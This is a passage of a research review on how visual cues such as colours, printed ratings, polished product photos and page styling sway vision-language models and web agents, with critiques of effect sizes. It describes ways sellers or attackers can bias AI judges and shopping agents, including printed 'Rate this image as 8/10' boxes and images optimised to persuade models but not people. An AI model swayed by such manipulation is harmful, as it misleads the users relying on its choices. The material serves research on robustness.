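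The factor of two follows from how the images were paired. The two images in each pair are unrelated, so their counts vary independently, and the standard deviation of the difference is close to √(s₁² + s₂²), which is exactly twice the denominator implied by the published values. For GPT-4o, this formula gives 3.91, and the actual figure is 3.88.

| Model | Published *d* | Usual two-group *d* | Paired *d* |
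|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.31 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.63 | 1.16 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 1.97 | 1.37 | 0.87 |
| Pixtral-12B | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The two-group figure is probably the better description because the pairing was arbitrary. By that measure, the effect sizes for four models stay above 0.8, the threshold for "large", so the correction changes the effect sizes more than the conclusion.

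The bigger problem is calling the effects "large". Here *d* compares the gap between categories with the variation among images, and GPT-4o's value is large for a change of 1.3 percentage points because its counts hardly varied. Asking each question more than 200 times would reduce the random part of that variation and raise *d* further, even if the model's behaviour stayed the same. For the same reason, these values aren't comparable with the average of 0.37 from research on priming in people, where the variation is mostly between individuals.

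### Red and green payoffs

In Ong's colour experiment, each model answered 1,000 times with mutual cooperation in green and mutual defection in red, and 1,000 times with the colours swapped. The first two columns of figures show how many times each model chose D.

| Model | C green, D red | C red, D green | Difference (percentage points) | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 82 | 6.9 | 0.16 |
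| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 17 | 21 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 380 | 964 | 58.4 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 408 | 463 | 5.5 | 0.06 |
| Pixtral-12B | 30 | 123 | 9.3 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.2 | 582 | 600 | 1.8 | 0.02 |

All six models leaned towards the green option, though the differences for Claude and Llama are small enough to be due to chance. A model's result on one kind of image is evidently a poor guide to its result on another. Claude had responded clearly to the pictures of people but not to the colours. Gemini had shown only a modest effect with the pictures of people, but it changed its choice in more than half of all answers when the colours were swapped.

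Without a plain table for comparison, it is hard to tell whether the models favored green or avoided red. Gemini always defected when given only the text, and defected 96% of the time when green was behind mutual defection. With green on cooperation and red on defection, it defected only 38% of the time. The green, the red or the two together seem to have caused this drop, though a plain table might have caused some of it too.

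The table itself seems to have affected Pixtral's choices. Pixtral defected in 3–12% of answers with a payoff table, 37% with text alone and 63–73% with pictures of people. The prompts were not identical, so some of that range may come from the wording, but the range is several times wider than the effect of swapping colours or changing a kind person to a selfish one.

### Three remedies

Ong tried two remedies on the pictures of people. In the first, he put the words "Ignoring the image" before the question. In the second, which he tested only on the three open models, he told the model to think step by step before answering, "using Theory of Mind and planning ahead". The table shows how many more times per 200 answers each model defected with a selfish image than with the paired kind image.

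| Model | No remedy | "Ignoring the image" | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.5 | 0.6 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10.3 | 6.1 | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.3 | 2.5 | Not tested |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 16.5 | 14.3 | 4.4 |
| Pixtral-12B | 19.0 | 15.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.6 | −2.3 | −5.4 |

With the instruction to ignore the image, the gap shrank by about three-quarters for both GPT-4o and Gemini. GPT-4o was the only model for which the change was statistically significant, and Ong concludes that it alone responded well. The instruction may well have helped Gemini too, but Gemini's counts varied so much between images that 30 pairs were too few to rule out chance.

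Telling Qwen and Pixtral to ignore the image did not make them ignore it. A model that ignored the image would defect about as often as it does with no image. Pixtral, told to ignore it, defected 127 times with kind images and 143 times with selfish ones, nearly the same as before and far from its baseline of 74. Qwen's overall defection rate moved closer to its baseline, but most of the gap between kind and selfish images remained.

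Step-by-step reasoning removed most of the gap in both models. Ong suggests that reasoning restates the relevant information and so draws attention away from the picture. With reasoning, Qwen also defected more often, 115–119 times per 200 instead of 60–77, as did Pixtral, 161–162 times instead of 126–147. Llama defected less. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found, as with Qwen and Pixtral, that reasoning made models less cooperative in social dilemmas.

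The remedy removed an image influence of about 8 percentage points in Qwen, but it also shifted Qwen's choices by 24 points. That is an improvement only if the reasoned choices are better, and this game gives no way to judge that. Ong also did no runs with reasoning and no image. Those runs would have shown whether the models were now choosing as they would have without the picture.

With reasoning, Llama defected slightly more often beside kind images than beside selfish ones. Ong takes this as a sign that reasoning can amplify an image's influence where there was little before, but the difference had a p-value of 0.11 and may be due to chance.

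The third remedy, masking, hides some of the visual tokens from the language model. Ong applied it to the coloured tables, in the version without a written explanation of the payoffs. He did not use it on the pictures of people, since those could simply be left out. Only Pixtral was suitable, because the method requires access to the model's attention. In this set-up, Pixtral defected 4 times in 1,000 when mutual cooperation was in green and 81 times when it was in red.

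He hid between 50% and 90% of the tokens, starting with either those that received the least attention from the final token or those least similar to the prompt's words. For each version, he also asked Pixtral eight simple questions about the amounts to check that it could still read the table.

The influence of colour began to fall steadily only after more than 70% of the tokens were removed, and it stayed statistically significant until 90%. By 80%, Pixtral could no longer read the table and was guessing the amounts. The remedy therefore destroyed the useful information before it removed the colour cue. This is not very surprising, because the numbers sit on top of the coloured cells and many tokens must carry both. The coloured background also covers a larger area than the digits, so a few remaining tokens may be enough to convey it.

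### Is the influence only 5–10%?

Near the end of the paper, Ong remarks that priming changed defection rates by only about 5–10% and may not be a serious concern in some uses. That range is a fair description of the typical result. Of the twelve comparisons across the two experiments, seven lie between 5 and about 10 percentage points, four are smaller, and one is larger. The median is about 5.4.

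The twelfth is Gemini's 58 points. A product normally runs on one model, not six, so an average would not help a developer who chose Gemini 2.0 Flash and showed it coloured tables. The developer could not have predicted the problem from Ong's own results either, because Gemini had looked fairly steady in the experiment with people. The remark also leaves out the 26-point change when Pixtral saw a kind image instead of none.

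Small changes in percentage points can also matter if the action is rare and harmful. GPT-4o defected six times as often when the colours were reversed, but still in only 8% of answers. This hardly matters in a game with imaginary dollars, but it would if D were, for example, an irreversible payment.

### Newer models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of either experiment on newer models. Exact replication is already impossible for some of the original models. Anthropic removed Claude 3.5 Haiku from its own platforms on 19 February 2026, according to its *Model deprecations* page. Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, which showed the largest effect, on 1 June 2026, and OpenAI plans to withdraw the tested version of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. Researchers can still run the open models, Qwen, Pixtral and Llama, themselves.

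Text-only studies suggest that newer models would have very different baselines from GPT-4o's. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Eight newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, defected essentially every time, while the version of GPT-4o that Ong used sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected. Selfish images could hardly raise defection in those eight models, but kind images might lower it.

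*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in repeated games. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in 99–100% of first rounds, and Gemini 3 Pro in 87%. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated at most 18.5% of the time in any round, which fits its constant defection in Ong's baseline. Its successors tend to start these games by cooperating, so an image may now be able to move them mainly toward defection, rather than toward cooperation.

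Anyone repeating the study would therefore face the problem of extreme baselines again, often without being able to change the temperature. They could instead adjust the payoffs, making defection less tempting or reducing what a player loses by cooperating, until the model sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects on the text alone. They could then add the pictures.

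## Colour, contrast and printed numbers as cues

A cue is a feature within an image, such as a colour or a printed number, that influences a decision without being evidence for it. The colours in Ong's payoff tables were cues, whereas the pictures of kind and selfish people in his game were primes. A developer can't remove a cue by leaving out the image, because the model has to use that image.

Two studies from 2026 measured cues on a larger scale, one by colouring words in sentences and the other by printing ratings on photographs. Both found that cues strongly affected some models and had very little effect on others. A small effect is reassuring only if the model could read the material.

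### Colouring the words of a sentence

Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, asked four open models to judge the sentiment of sentences shown as images. They generated 100 short sentences containing both positive and negative words, like "The new system is excellent but has terrible design". Each sentence had 37 versions. One was all in black, and the other 36 had either the positive or the negative words in colour, using six hues at three strengths. The wording and layout stayed the same, so any two versions of a sentence form a counterfactual image pair that differs only in colour.

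The models labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers scored these labels +1, 0 and −1. The sentiment bias of a colour condition *c* is

B(c) = average score in condition c − average score with every word in black.

A bias of +0.42 could mean that 42 of the 100 sentences moved up by one label, or that 21 moved from negative to positive. The table gives each model's highest and lowest bias on the short sentences, and the difference between them. The last two columns cover a second set of 100 longer sentences, with the positive words in one half and the negative words in the other.

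| Model | Highest (short) | Lowest (short) | Range (short) | Range (long) | Half that decided the label (long) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | +0.42 | −0.48 | 0.90 | 0.00 | Second, 100% of the time |
| IDEFICS2-8B | +0.16 | −0.36 | 0.52 | 0.78 | First, 93% |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | +0.06 | −0.06 | 0.12 | 0.16 | First, 97% |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | +0.03 | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | Second, 100% |

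All four models date from 2024, and the study included no newer ones.

Qwen2-VL's labels were most positive when the positive words were green or blue, and most negative when the negative words were red. The colours may have worked through their meaning, with green suggesting "good" and red "bad", or they may have made some words stand out. To explore the first possibility, Ide and colleagues fed images of single coloured words to CLIP, a widely used image encoder. Green moved CLIP's internal representation towards "good", and blue moved it towards "bad". Yet blue positive words gave Qwen2-VL one of its largest positive shifts, which fits emphasis better than meaning. The conditions with positive words in red can separate the two explanations, because red should make the label more positive if colour works through emphasis and less positive if it works through meaning.

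If the models respond to coloured words because colour signals emphasis, their behaviour is easier to defend. People colour words to stress them, so when a sentence makes one good point and one bad point, a reader may reasonably take the coloured one as the main message.

On the long sentences, colour had no effect on Qwen2-VL, which always followed the second half. Ide and colleagues conclude that position tends to override colour in longer, structured text. This holds for Qwen2-VL, but IDEFICS2 became more sensitive to colour. Qwen2-VL would seem perfectly robust to colour if tested only on the long sentences, and the least robust of the four models if tested only on the short ones.

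### The largest of 36 shifts

The table shows the highest and lowest of 36 shifts for each model, and the extremes of that many measurements can look large even without a systematic effect. Suppose colour had no consistent effect, but each colour condition moved 10 of the 100 labels one step up or down at random. The bias would then have a standard deviation of about 0.03, and the highest and lowest of 36 independent values would typically be about +0.07 and −0.07. LLaVA-Vicuna's extremes of +0.06 and −0.06 are no larger than that.

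Chance can't explain Qwen2-VL's results. Even if all 100 labels moved one step at random in every condition, the highest of 36 values would typically reach only about +0.21, half the actual figure. IDEFICS2's −0.36 is also well outside that range.

The extremes still overstate the effect of a typical coloured document, so the average over colours is more useful for ordinary documents. The extremes are more relevant to a developer worried about manipulation, since an attacker will pick whichever colour works best. Even then, the tester should choose the colour using one set of sentences and measure its effect on another.

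### Decoy words in faint text

In another experiment, Ide and colleagues reduced the contrast of the text instead of changing its colour. They took 100 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and put each question and a passage containing its answer in one image. The text was in one of six shades of grey, from nearly black to nearly white. In some versions, either the correct answer or a decoy stayed fully black. The decoy was the word in the passage closest in meaning to the answer.

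F1 measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the words in a model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer. The decoy rate is the share of answers that contain the decoy when the decoy is in black.

| Model | F1, no phrase in black | F1, answer in black | F1, decoy in black | Decoy rate, darkest grey | Decoy rate, palest grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.745 | 0.828 | 0.738 | 4% | 6% |
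| IDEFICS2-8B | 0.054 | 0.064 | 0.052 | 24% | 36% |
| LLaVA-Vicuna-7B | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.055 | 19% | 25% |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.052 | 27% | 27% |

The darkest grey is one step away from black on a scale of 255, so the decoy doesn't stand out. The decoy rates in that column are therefore a baseline, and only the increase above it can be due to contrast. The increase is 12 percentage points for IDEFICS2, 6 for LLaVA-Vicuna, 2 for Qwen2-VL and none for LLaVA-Mistral.

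Three models gave the decoy in about a fifth to a quarter of answers even when nothing drew attention to it. This may be partly because the decoy rate counts any answer that contains the decoy, and a model that copies out a long stretch of the passage will often include it. Ide and colleagues take the F1 scores near 0.05 as a sign that these models could barely read the passages, but long answers could be part of the reason, since F1 penalises surplus words.

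Qwen2-VL, the only model that clearly could do the task, gained 0.083 when the correct answer was in black and lost only 0.007 when the decoy was in black. It apparently used the emphasis when the emphasis agreed with the rest of the passage and mostly ignored it otherwise.

### Robustness through incapacity

A model that can't read a sentence won't change its answer when the words change colour, so a perfect robustness score may only mean that the model can't read the text. The two LLaVA models are likely examples, since they had the smallest colour effects on short sentences and very low F1 scores.

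The evidence against them is mixed, though. IDEFICS2 had an equally low F1, yet colour strongly affected its labels. LLaVA-Mistral's label matched the second half of every long sentence. If the set contained both orders in similar numbers, the model must have read the words to do this. But if the negative words nearly always came second, a model that always answered "negative" would do almost as well. A simple check would be to give each model sentences with only positive or only negative words. If a model can't label those correctly, we can't conclude anything from its steadiness on mixed sentences.

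van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, built a stricter check into their tests. They asked each model to transcribe the text in an image, and they analysed only the questions whose letters and digits it had transcribed perfectly. They tested 15 models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 1,085 multiple-choice exam questions. Each question came in three fonts and at three resolutions, plus one version in colour. The choice of font made little difference, but most models answered more accurately when the text was coloured than when it was black. Red and yellow helped most, and several models gained more than 5% in relative terms.

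Colour can therefore matter even when a model reads perfectly, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Each question appeared in only one of six colours, which leaves about 180 questions per colour. For a model that gets 70% of them right, a relative gain of 5% is about six questions. Singling out the best colours may also overstate the gain, because some colours will score higher by chance. The same problem arises when singling out the largest of 36 shifts.

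Models may not detect some kinds of styling at all. In *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026), most models named the colour of printed text correctly more than 97% of the time, but the best of them identified its style (regular, bold, italic or bold italic) only 33.6% of the time. A test that used bold to emphasise words might find no influence because the models didn't detect the bold, although a model may still respond to a feature it can't name.

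Better reading ability could make a model either easier or harder to mislead with words printed on a picture. A model has to read the word to be misled by it, but a more capable model may also be better at telling what the question is about. *SCAM* (2025), a test of such printed words, found that models with larger language components read better and were harder to mislead. It also cites an earlier study that found better readers were easier to mislead.

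Results from newer models support the idea that larger models are less swayed by printed words. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) printed the name of one object over a photograph of another and asked which of 16 options best described the image. Among the answers that named either object, the smallest Qwen3.5 model (0.8 billion parameters) chose the one in the photograph 29.4% of the time, and the largest (27 billion) 96.5%. The share also rose with model size in InternVL3.5, from 39.5% to 95.2%. People chose the photographed object 67.5% of the time, so the printed word swayed the largest models less than it swayed people.

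### Ratings printed on photographs

Rating the beauty of a street is a much vaguer task than choosing between two objects, where the model has something definite to recognise. Shalankin (2026), in *Don't Look at the Numbers*, collected 700 Google Street View photographs from 14 cities and printed "Rate this image as 0/10" on each one, in black on a white box. Further copies had 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 in place of the 0. Six open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters rated the visual appeal of each photograph from 0 to 10.

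The printed number explained between 18% and 77% of the variance in scores, depending on the model. This share, called η² (eta squared), is 0 if the average score is the same for every printed number and 1 if the number completely determines the score. It was lowest for Gemma-4-E4B, whose scores differed from those for the clean photographs by an average of 0.63 points, and highest for Qwen3-VL-8B, whose scores differed by an average of 2.42 points. The two measures can rank models differently, because η² also depends on how much a model's scores vary for other reasons. One model with an η² of 0.63 had an average difference of 1.36 points, while another with an η² of 0.44 had an average difference of 1.60.

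When the prompt asked for a score straight away and the box contained 2, 4, 6 or 8, Qwen3-VL-8B gave exactly that number for every photograph, whether the street was in Lagos or Paris. Its average score for the clean photographs was about 4.6. Asking models to analyse the image step by step before scoring it did not remove the influence of the number.

A white box covers part of the view, so a model might reasonably find the photograph less appealing. Comparing the scores given with two different printed numbers avoids this problem, since the box is there both times. The difference between the two average scores is divided by the difference between the two printed numbers to give an index. The index is 0 when the number has no influence and 1 when the model follows it fully. Between the printed 0 and the printed 8, it is 0.92 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.37 for MiniCPM-V-4, which Shalankin describes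 as comparatively resistant.

Shalankin also blurred and compressed the photographs and had Qwen3-VL-4B rate them again. The heaviest blur, which made the photographs almost unrecognisable, lowered the ratings by 2.15 points, about as much as the printed numbers shifted them on average (2.09 points). This is a fairer comparison than the one in the paper's abstract, which puts the effect of the numbers at 2.5 times that of "severe image quality degradation". That ratio is based on the average shift for all six kinds of damage, 0.85 points, but some of the damage was mild, and moderate compression even raised the scores.

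Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Fooling the LVLM Judges* that image edits that contain no numbers can still raise a model's ratings. Eight models judged how well 500 AI-generated images matched the instructions used to make them. Printing the instruction on the image raised GPT-4o's average score for indoor scenes from 1.14 to 1.64, and drawing boxes around objects raised it to 2.05. GPT-4.1's average rose less, from 1.78 to 1.89 with the printed instruction and 2.01 with the boxes. Warning GPT-4.1-mini to disregard superficial changes barely helped. Black borders raised its scores by 10.4% without the warning and by 10.1% with it.

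Hwang and colleagues describe all the judges as vulnerable, but the evidence is weaker for some than for others. GPT-4o-mini's average score rose in 65% of the combinations of edit and picture type, compared with the roughly 50% that would rise by chance if the edits had no effect.

### Obeying, copying or anchoring?

Shalankin calls the effect of the printed ratings "anchoring". *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) defines anchoring as a shift in an estimate towards an arbitrary number that the judge has just seen, a bias that Tversky and Kahneman described in people in 1974. But "Rate this image as 8/10" is also an instruction, and a model that answers 8 may just be obeying it, which would be a different fault from anchoring.

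Shalankin tried three other wordings on three of the models, testing each wording with the full set of numbers: "Score: 8/10", "Another person rated this 8/10" and "8/10" alone. "Score: 8/10" had the strongest effect of the four wordings, although it contains no instruction. It made Qwen3-VL-4B copy the printed 8 every time. The wording about another person generally had the weakest effect, and the bare number had no significant effect on Gemma-4-E4B.

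Obedience therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the rest may not be anchoring either. The prompt asked the model to return its answer in a field named "score", and the picture contained a value labelled "Score". Models that can read forms and receipts have had plenty of training in copying a labelled value into the matching field. Exact copying looks more like form-filling than anchoring, which would move the model's answer only part of the way towards the number.

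Alternatively, the models may have treated the printed score as evidence of the photograph's appeal. If so, "Another person rated this 8/10" should have had a strong effect, since another person's opinion is also some evidence of appeal. Its effect was weak, which counts against this explanation, although a model might give more weight to an official-looking score than to a stranger's opinion.

A test for anchoring needs a number that has nothing to do with the rating. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), which studies language models without pictures, includes tasks with a demonstrably irrelevant number for this reason. On a street photograph, the same white box could read "Bus 8" or "House 8". If the ratings still moved towards 8, anchoring would be the best explanation. If they stopped moving, the models must have been treating the original text as an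 instruction, an entry in a form or a piece of evidence. A bare "8/10" did not affect Gemma-4-E4B's ratings, which suggests that this model, at least, responds to a number only when the text gives it a meaning.

Two easier checks would also help distinguish anchoring from copying. The first is to rename the field from "score" to "appeal", which should weaken the effect of "Score: 8/10" if models are copying the printed score into a field of the same name, but not if they are anchoring. The second is to look at the individual ratings as well as the average. An average halfway between the clean rating and the printed number could mean that every rating moved halfway, as anchoring would predict, or that the model copied the number half of the time.

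Developers need to know the cause because each cause has a different remedy. If "Score: 8/10" influences a model because the model is filling in a form, training it to disregard orders in pictures would not help. Renaming the field could help in that case, but it would not reduce anchoring.

Ratings of visual appeal are probably among the judgements most easily swayed by printed numbers. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways* cites earlier work in which anchors shifted language models' answers more when the models were unsure, even if they were right, than when they were confident, even if they were wrong. A street has no correct score out of 10, so a model has little basis for confidence in its rating. Printed numbers may have less effect on questions with clear answers.

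### Shape, texture and the role of the vision encoder

A VLM's preference for one cue over another may come from its vision encoder. In 2025, Gavrikov and colleagues tested how much of this preference VLMs inherit, using pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, based only 22% of its decisions on shape. The figure was about 60% for the CLIP encoder found in many VLMs, and between 53% and 74% for most of the VLMs.

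The VLMs sometimes chose differently from their encoders. LLaVA v1.5 13B and LLaVA-NeXT 34B use the same CLIP encoder, but the first chose shape 4.2 percentage points more often than the encoder did and the second 3.9 points less often. The encoder evidently passes on information about both cues, and the language model helps to decide between them. The three models whose probabilities the researchers examined gave nearly all the probability to one of the two objects. These models are now several generations old.

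A model's inability to recognise shapes and textures can also distort this measurement. The usual score is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model recognising 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one recognising 80% and 20%. Both appear to prefer shape by four to one, but the first can hardly recognise anything. Many of the standard test pictures are also hard to make out. When Kim and colleagues asked people to name the textures in them, agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model may therefore give few texture answers because the textures are hard to recognise, not because it prefers shape.

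Telling a model what to look at can be a very effective way to correct an unwanted preference. In Gavrikov and colleagues' newer study with printed words, Gemma-4-E4B went by the printed word 10.8% of the time under a neutral prompt and 99.6% of the time when the prompt asked for the word. When a prompt asked for the object instead, all four models tested this way chose it at least 96% of the time. These prompts came from an automated search and named the exact cue, whereas the warning that failed in Hwang and colleagues' test mentioned only superficial changes in general.

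Instructions were much less effective for other cues. When one photograph partly covered another, no prompt made any of the four models choose the requested one more than about 76% of the time. Prompts hardly helped the models pick out one of three objects combined in the red, green and blue channels of a single image. The visual tokens carried too little usable information for the language model to tell such cues apart. With learned tokens added to the vision encoder, the two models that received them chose the requested photograph 97–99% of the time, but adding these tokens requires access to the model's internals, which users of closed models don't have.

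## Choosing between pictures of products, places and people

When a shopper asks an assistant which of two chairs is better, there is often no correct answer. Researchers can still measure how pictures influence the choice, and have done so with products, houses, hotels, web pages and faces. The models usually favoured the more polished picture, as did people given similar choices. Whether this similarity to people makes the models' preference acceptable depends on what the choice is for and whether a person is being judged.

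### From choices to utilities

Economists infer what people value from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. Cherep and colleagues apply it to pictures. They assume that each picture has a utility, *U*, which enters the same S-shaped curve as the temperature formula:

P(A over B) = σ(U(A) − U(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose chair A is a little sturdier than chair B at the same price, and its utility is 0.5 higher when both are shown against a white background. The model then picks A 62% of the time. Now B's seller changes the background of B's photo to a sunlit terrace, which raises B's utility by 0.9. The difference in utility becomes 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, and the model picks A only 40% of the time. The terrace has an influence of 22 percentage points, and the shopper now gets the less sturdy chair 60% of the time.

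The formula can also convert a win rate into a utility gap. If one picture wins 71% of the time, the gap is ln(0.71/0.29), or about 0.9. Testers can use this to compare different kinds of changes on one scale. If a $10 discount raised B's utility by 0.3, and each further $10 had the same effect, the terrace would affect this model's choices as much as a $30 discount.

A utility summarises a model's choices and need not correspond to anything stored inside the model. If A beats B 71% of the time and B beats C 71% of the time, the formula predicts that A beats C 86% of the time. But a model that judges one pair by price and another by lighting could choose differently, and then no single number per picture would describe its choices. Cherep and colleagues report plain choice rates, so their main results don't depend on the formula.

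### Editing pictures until models prefer them

The study covered four tasks: recommending a product, a house, a hotel or a job candidate. Each task had 100 pictures. All the houses had prices near the average for their dataset, and the job candidates were computer-generated people.

An image editor first made each picture more appealing, under the instruction to keep the product, the house structure, the hotel space or the person's identity unchanged. Three automated methods then tried to improve on this simple edit. The one that most models liked best works as a contest:

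1. The editor makes two versions of the original picture.
2. Three judges, all Gemini 3 Flash with different prompts, compare the versions twice, with the order swapped. A judge's vote counts only if it picks the same version both times. Each judge also explains what would have made it choose the other one.
3. A language model turns these comments into three new sets of editing instructions for the losing side, and the editor carries them out.
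4. The new versions compete against the current winner, and the strongest takes the loser's place.
5. The contest repeats until the votes split about evenly, or for at most 30 rounds. The average was 17.4.

Nine models then chose between originals, simple edits and optimised versions. The two pictures in a trial always showed different items, such as one hotel's optimised photo and another hotel's original. Because the comparisons included every item in every version, differences in hotel quality should largely cancel out. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each version won, averaged over the four tasks. A model with no preference would score 50% in every column.

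| Chooser | Original | Simple edit | Optimised | Optimised minus original (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 22.4 | 57.1 | 73.4 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 56.5 | 71.5 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.5 | 53.2 | 72.3 | 45.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.3 | 53.3 | 70.6 | 43.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28.4 | 56.1 | 69.9 | 41.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29.0 | 54.4 | 70.2 | 41.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.4 | 56.4 | 67.9 | 37.5 |
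| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.4 | 53.6 | 67.7 | 37.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.6 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 34.7 |
| People | 28.9 | 58.8 | 66.3 | 37.4 |

About two-thirds of the models' average shift came from the simple edit, which takes one sentence to request. Across tasks and methods, that edit raised choice rates by roughly 20 to 40 points over the original. The contest and one of the other two methods often added another 10 to 30 points. The study includes no models released in 2026.

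Sellers wouldn't need to run the contest themselves. Cherep and colleagues summarised what the optimised pictures had in common in a single editing instruction. On new pictures, edits made with this instruction beat the simple edit in three of the four tasks.

The summaries show that the edits to houses and hotels, like some of the edits to products, changed more than the scenery. Houses gained twilight skies and tidy lawns, but also pools, patios and outdoor kitchens. Hotels gained velvet armchairs, marble tables and indoor trees. A pool is a good reason to prefer a house, so a model that picks the house with the pool is reading the picture correctly. If the pool doesn't exist, the seller has deceived the model, and the remedy is to check the listing. Training the model to ignore pools would make it worse at choosing houses. The evidence of unwarranted influence would be clearer if the researchers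 had tested lighting and backdrops separately from the added amenities.

Volunteers tested whether the items stayed recognisable by matching originals to optimised versions in sets of ten, with two volunteers for each pair. Only 11 of 400 pairs were mismatched by both volunteers, and ten of those showed people. But a house with a new pool is still easy to match to its original, so passing this check doesn't mean that the two pictures show the same facts.

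### Where people and models part ways

Cherep and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 154 people. In the first, 64 people made the same kind of choices as the models. Their preference for optimised pictures was 37.4 points, which is within the models' range and close to the figures for the two Claude models. The models' figures are probably a little inflated by comparison, because the researchers dropped any pair on which a model changed its answer when the pictures were reordered, and this removed many pairs where the model had only a weak preference. People's preference was strongest for job candidates (54 points) and weakest for products (22 points).

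The models' choices no longer resemble people's when all the pictures are already polished. In the second experiment, 50 people compared the final pictures from the three optimisation methods and chose each method's pictures 48–52% of the time. The models' preferences were much stronger. Pictures from the weakest method won only 13% of their comparisons when Qwen3-VL chose and 31% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose, compared with 51% when people chose. If people had shared a preference that strong, it would have been obvious in their 1,600 comparisons.

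This is probably because the two stronger methods kept whichever picture a Gemini judge chose, while the weakest revised its editing instructions without comparing pictures. Repeated selection by one model seems to have found features that also influence other models' choices but have little effect on people's. Both people and models choose polished pictures over plain ones, but further edits can be designed to influence only models.

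Models may also be poor at predicting which images persuade people. *Do Vision–Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?* compared models' judgments with human ratings, using images on which the raters largely agreed, and found that the models called too many of the images highly persuasive.

### Making the pictures alike before choosing

One defence is to remove the differences in presentation before the model chooses. Cherep and colleagues did this with a method they call normalisation, in which a model listed the differences between two pictures and wrote instructions for removing them, and the image editor carried them out. Three passes brought the models' choices closer to an even split than one pass did, but the models still favoured the optimised pictures. Their answers also depended more often on which picture came first, as expected when two pictures are nearly equal.

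Normalisation removed most of people's preference for the optimised pictures. Averaged over the four tasks, people chose the optimised picture over the original 74% of the time before normalisation and 55% after three passes. For products, the preference disappeared.

However, the method has a serious drawback, which is that it might remove real differences between the options. It edits both pictures, and the originals came out looking more like the optimised ones. The instructions were to remove "every single difference" apart from the protected item itself. If one house really had a pool, normalisation might erase it or add one to the other house. A developer could avoid this by editing only features known to be irrelevant, such as the colour of the sky, but would first have to list them.

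### Page design and clicks

A web agent, a model that operates a browser, sees its options laid out on a page, so both the layout and the photographs can influence its choice. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) saved copies of five real pages: laptops on Amazon, headphones on eBay, hotels on Booking and Expedia, and news on NPR. They took the first item on each page as the target and changed only its CSS, the code that controls appearance, so the words stayed the same. This gave 48 variants in eight families: background colour, text colour, font, font size, position on the page, size of the item's box, sharpness and order in the list.

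Agents saw part of the page at a time and could scroll up and down before clicking. Each agent made 50 attempts per variant on each page where the variant applied. The target click rate is the share of attempts in which the click landed inside the target's box. The target mention rate is the share in which a separate language model judged that the agent's written reasoning mentioned the target.

| Agent | Click rate, original page | Highest click rate | Lowest click rate |
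|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS 7B | 25.6% | 40.9% (24-pixel text) | 6.0% (moved to sidebar) |
| OpenAI CUA | 36.4% | 49.6% (orange background) | 5.5% (moved to sidebar) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.0% | 68.0% (box enlarged 1.5 times) | 6.0% (photo slightly blurred) |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 28.0% | 77.0% (green background) | 3.0% (moved to end of list) |

With about 250 attempts per variant, the best of 48 variants would typically score about six points above the original by chance alone. The gains in the table are at least twice that. All four agents date from 2025 or earlier, and the study didn't test larger ones.

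Coloured backgrounds raised the click rate by an average of 11.7 points. Larger boxes also raised it, while moving the target down the list lowered it for nearly every agent. Blurring the whole box, including the text, reduced clicks much more than blurring only the photo, which suggests that the agents relied mainly on the text. Fonts and text colours had no consistent effect overall, though the five most effective variants for UI-TARS all changed the font or text size. As in Ong's experiments, the average across models poorly predicts how any one model behaves.

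The mention rate was meant to show whether a variant worked by drawing the agent's attention. That explanation fits OpenAI's agent fairly well, since the most effective backgrounds mostly raised mentions along with clicks. It doesn't fit GLM-4.1V, which clicked the target in 77% of attempts with the green background but mentioned it in only 40%, about as often as on the original page. So in at least 37% of attempts, it clicked the target without mentioning it in its reasoning.

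Some of these influences are reasonable. Shops usually put the most relevant items first, so position is weak evidence of quality, and a coloured box may mark a recommended offer. The influence of a larger font is harder to justify. The target always started at the top, so the results don't show how far a bright background could lift an item that started in twentieth place, which is the case that would matter most to sellers.

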